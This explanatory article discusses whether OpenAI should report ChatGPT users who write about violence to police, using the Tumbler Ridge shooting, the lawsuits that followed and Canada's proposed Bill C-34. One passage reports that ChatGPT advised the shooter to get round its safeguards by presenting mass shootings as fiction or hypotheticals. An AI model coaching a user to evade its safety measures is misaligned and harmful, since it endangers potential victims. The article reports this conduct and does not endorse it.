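Most people who write about violence to a chatbot will never attack anyone, so even careful reviewers would report many harmless users. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 accounts a year contained conversations as worrying as hers, and that ten of the owners would go on to kill. If OpenAI reported every account, 999 in every 1,000 reports would be about someone harmless. By the threshold formula, reporting them would be just about worthwhile if a needless report did one thousandth as much harm as a missed attack. If it did one hundredth as much, the chance of an attack would have to be about 1 percent, ten times higher than in this example. These calculations assume that a report always prevents the attack. If it did so only half the time, the required chance would roughly double.

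The harm of a needless report depends on how the police respond. A quiet conversation at home may do little damage, but police pointed guns at the student at Kenwood High School because of a report that someone had already found to be false. A person in a mental health crisis may be in more danger from a police visit.

The words are also hard to interpret. Novelists write about murder, and people in distress may describe violent thoughts because they want help to resist them. Those people may stop looking for help if they expect a chatbot to report them. But OpenAI cannot simply exempt fiction. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) cites a report in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical.

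Critics also object that voluntary reports could let police read private conversations without a judge's approval. When a government requests a user's data, OpenAI (2025) requires either valid legal process or an honest belief that someone is in urgent danger of death or serious injury. A much looser standard for voluntary reports would weaken that protection.

Nobody has shown what the police would have done with a report in June 2025, or that it would have prevented the shooting. Still, the case for earlier reporting is stronger when trained reviewers have read the conversations and consider a threat credible, even if they don't expect violence soon. It is weak when only an automated system has flagged the account. In either case, the report should say what the user wrote and how uncertain the reviewers are, so that the police don't treat a prediction like a sighting of a weapon.

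### Lawsuits and a Canadian bill

American courts may soon decide whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report. By September 2026, families of the victims had filed seven lawsuits in the federal court for Northern California. School staff and students filed another 30 (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*), and British Columbia sued later that month (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). By mid-November there were 41 lawsuits.

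On 18 November, OpenAI and Altman asked the court to dismiss them all. They argue that they had no duty to warn the police, and that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books and video games. Mark Stacey, a plaintiff who lost his wife in the shooting, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

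The comparison is imperfect because a therapist knows the patient and can ask further questions, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had only an account to read. But the precedent shows that a prediction of violence can override a duty of confidentiality, at least when a trained person has made the prediction.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep everything sealed and ordered the chat logs released on 8 December, with narrow redactions and without the conversations about weapons and explosives. She said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems, so the cases concern what the chatbot wrote as well as what the company failed to report. News reports up to 5 December mentioned no ruling on the motion to dismiss. In Canada, OpenAI is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner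 to hand over documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

Canada's Parliament is considering Bill C-34. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, if a user expressed an intention to hurt someone, a regulated chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to support from a human. A new Digital Safety Commission would also issue guidelines on when services should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, and services would have to be open about their thresholds for reporting in a crisis.

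Bill C-34 would require companies to give the commission any criteria they have for passing conversations to the RCMP, which falls short of a fixed duty to report. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* nevertheless predicts that companies will treat the requirement as encouragement to disclose sensitive chats. This is plausible because a company that reports too little risks lawsuits like those over Tumbler Ridge, while users may never learn that it reported them. The government's legal review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect.

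The commission's guidelines could reduce the risk of over-reporting by requiring companies to publish how many accounts they refer and the RCMP to publish how many of those referrals reveal a real danger. The bill is still in a House of Commons committee, which will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).
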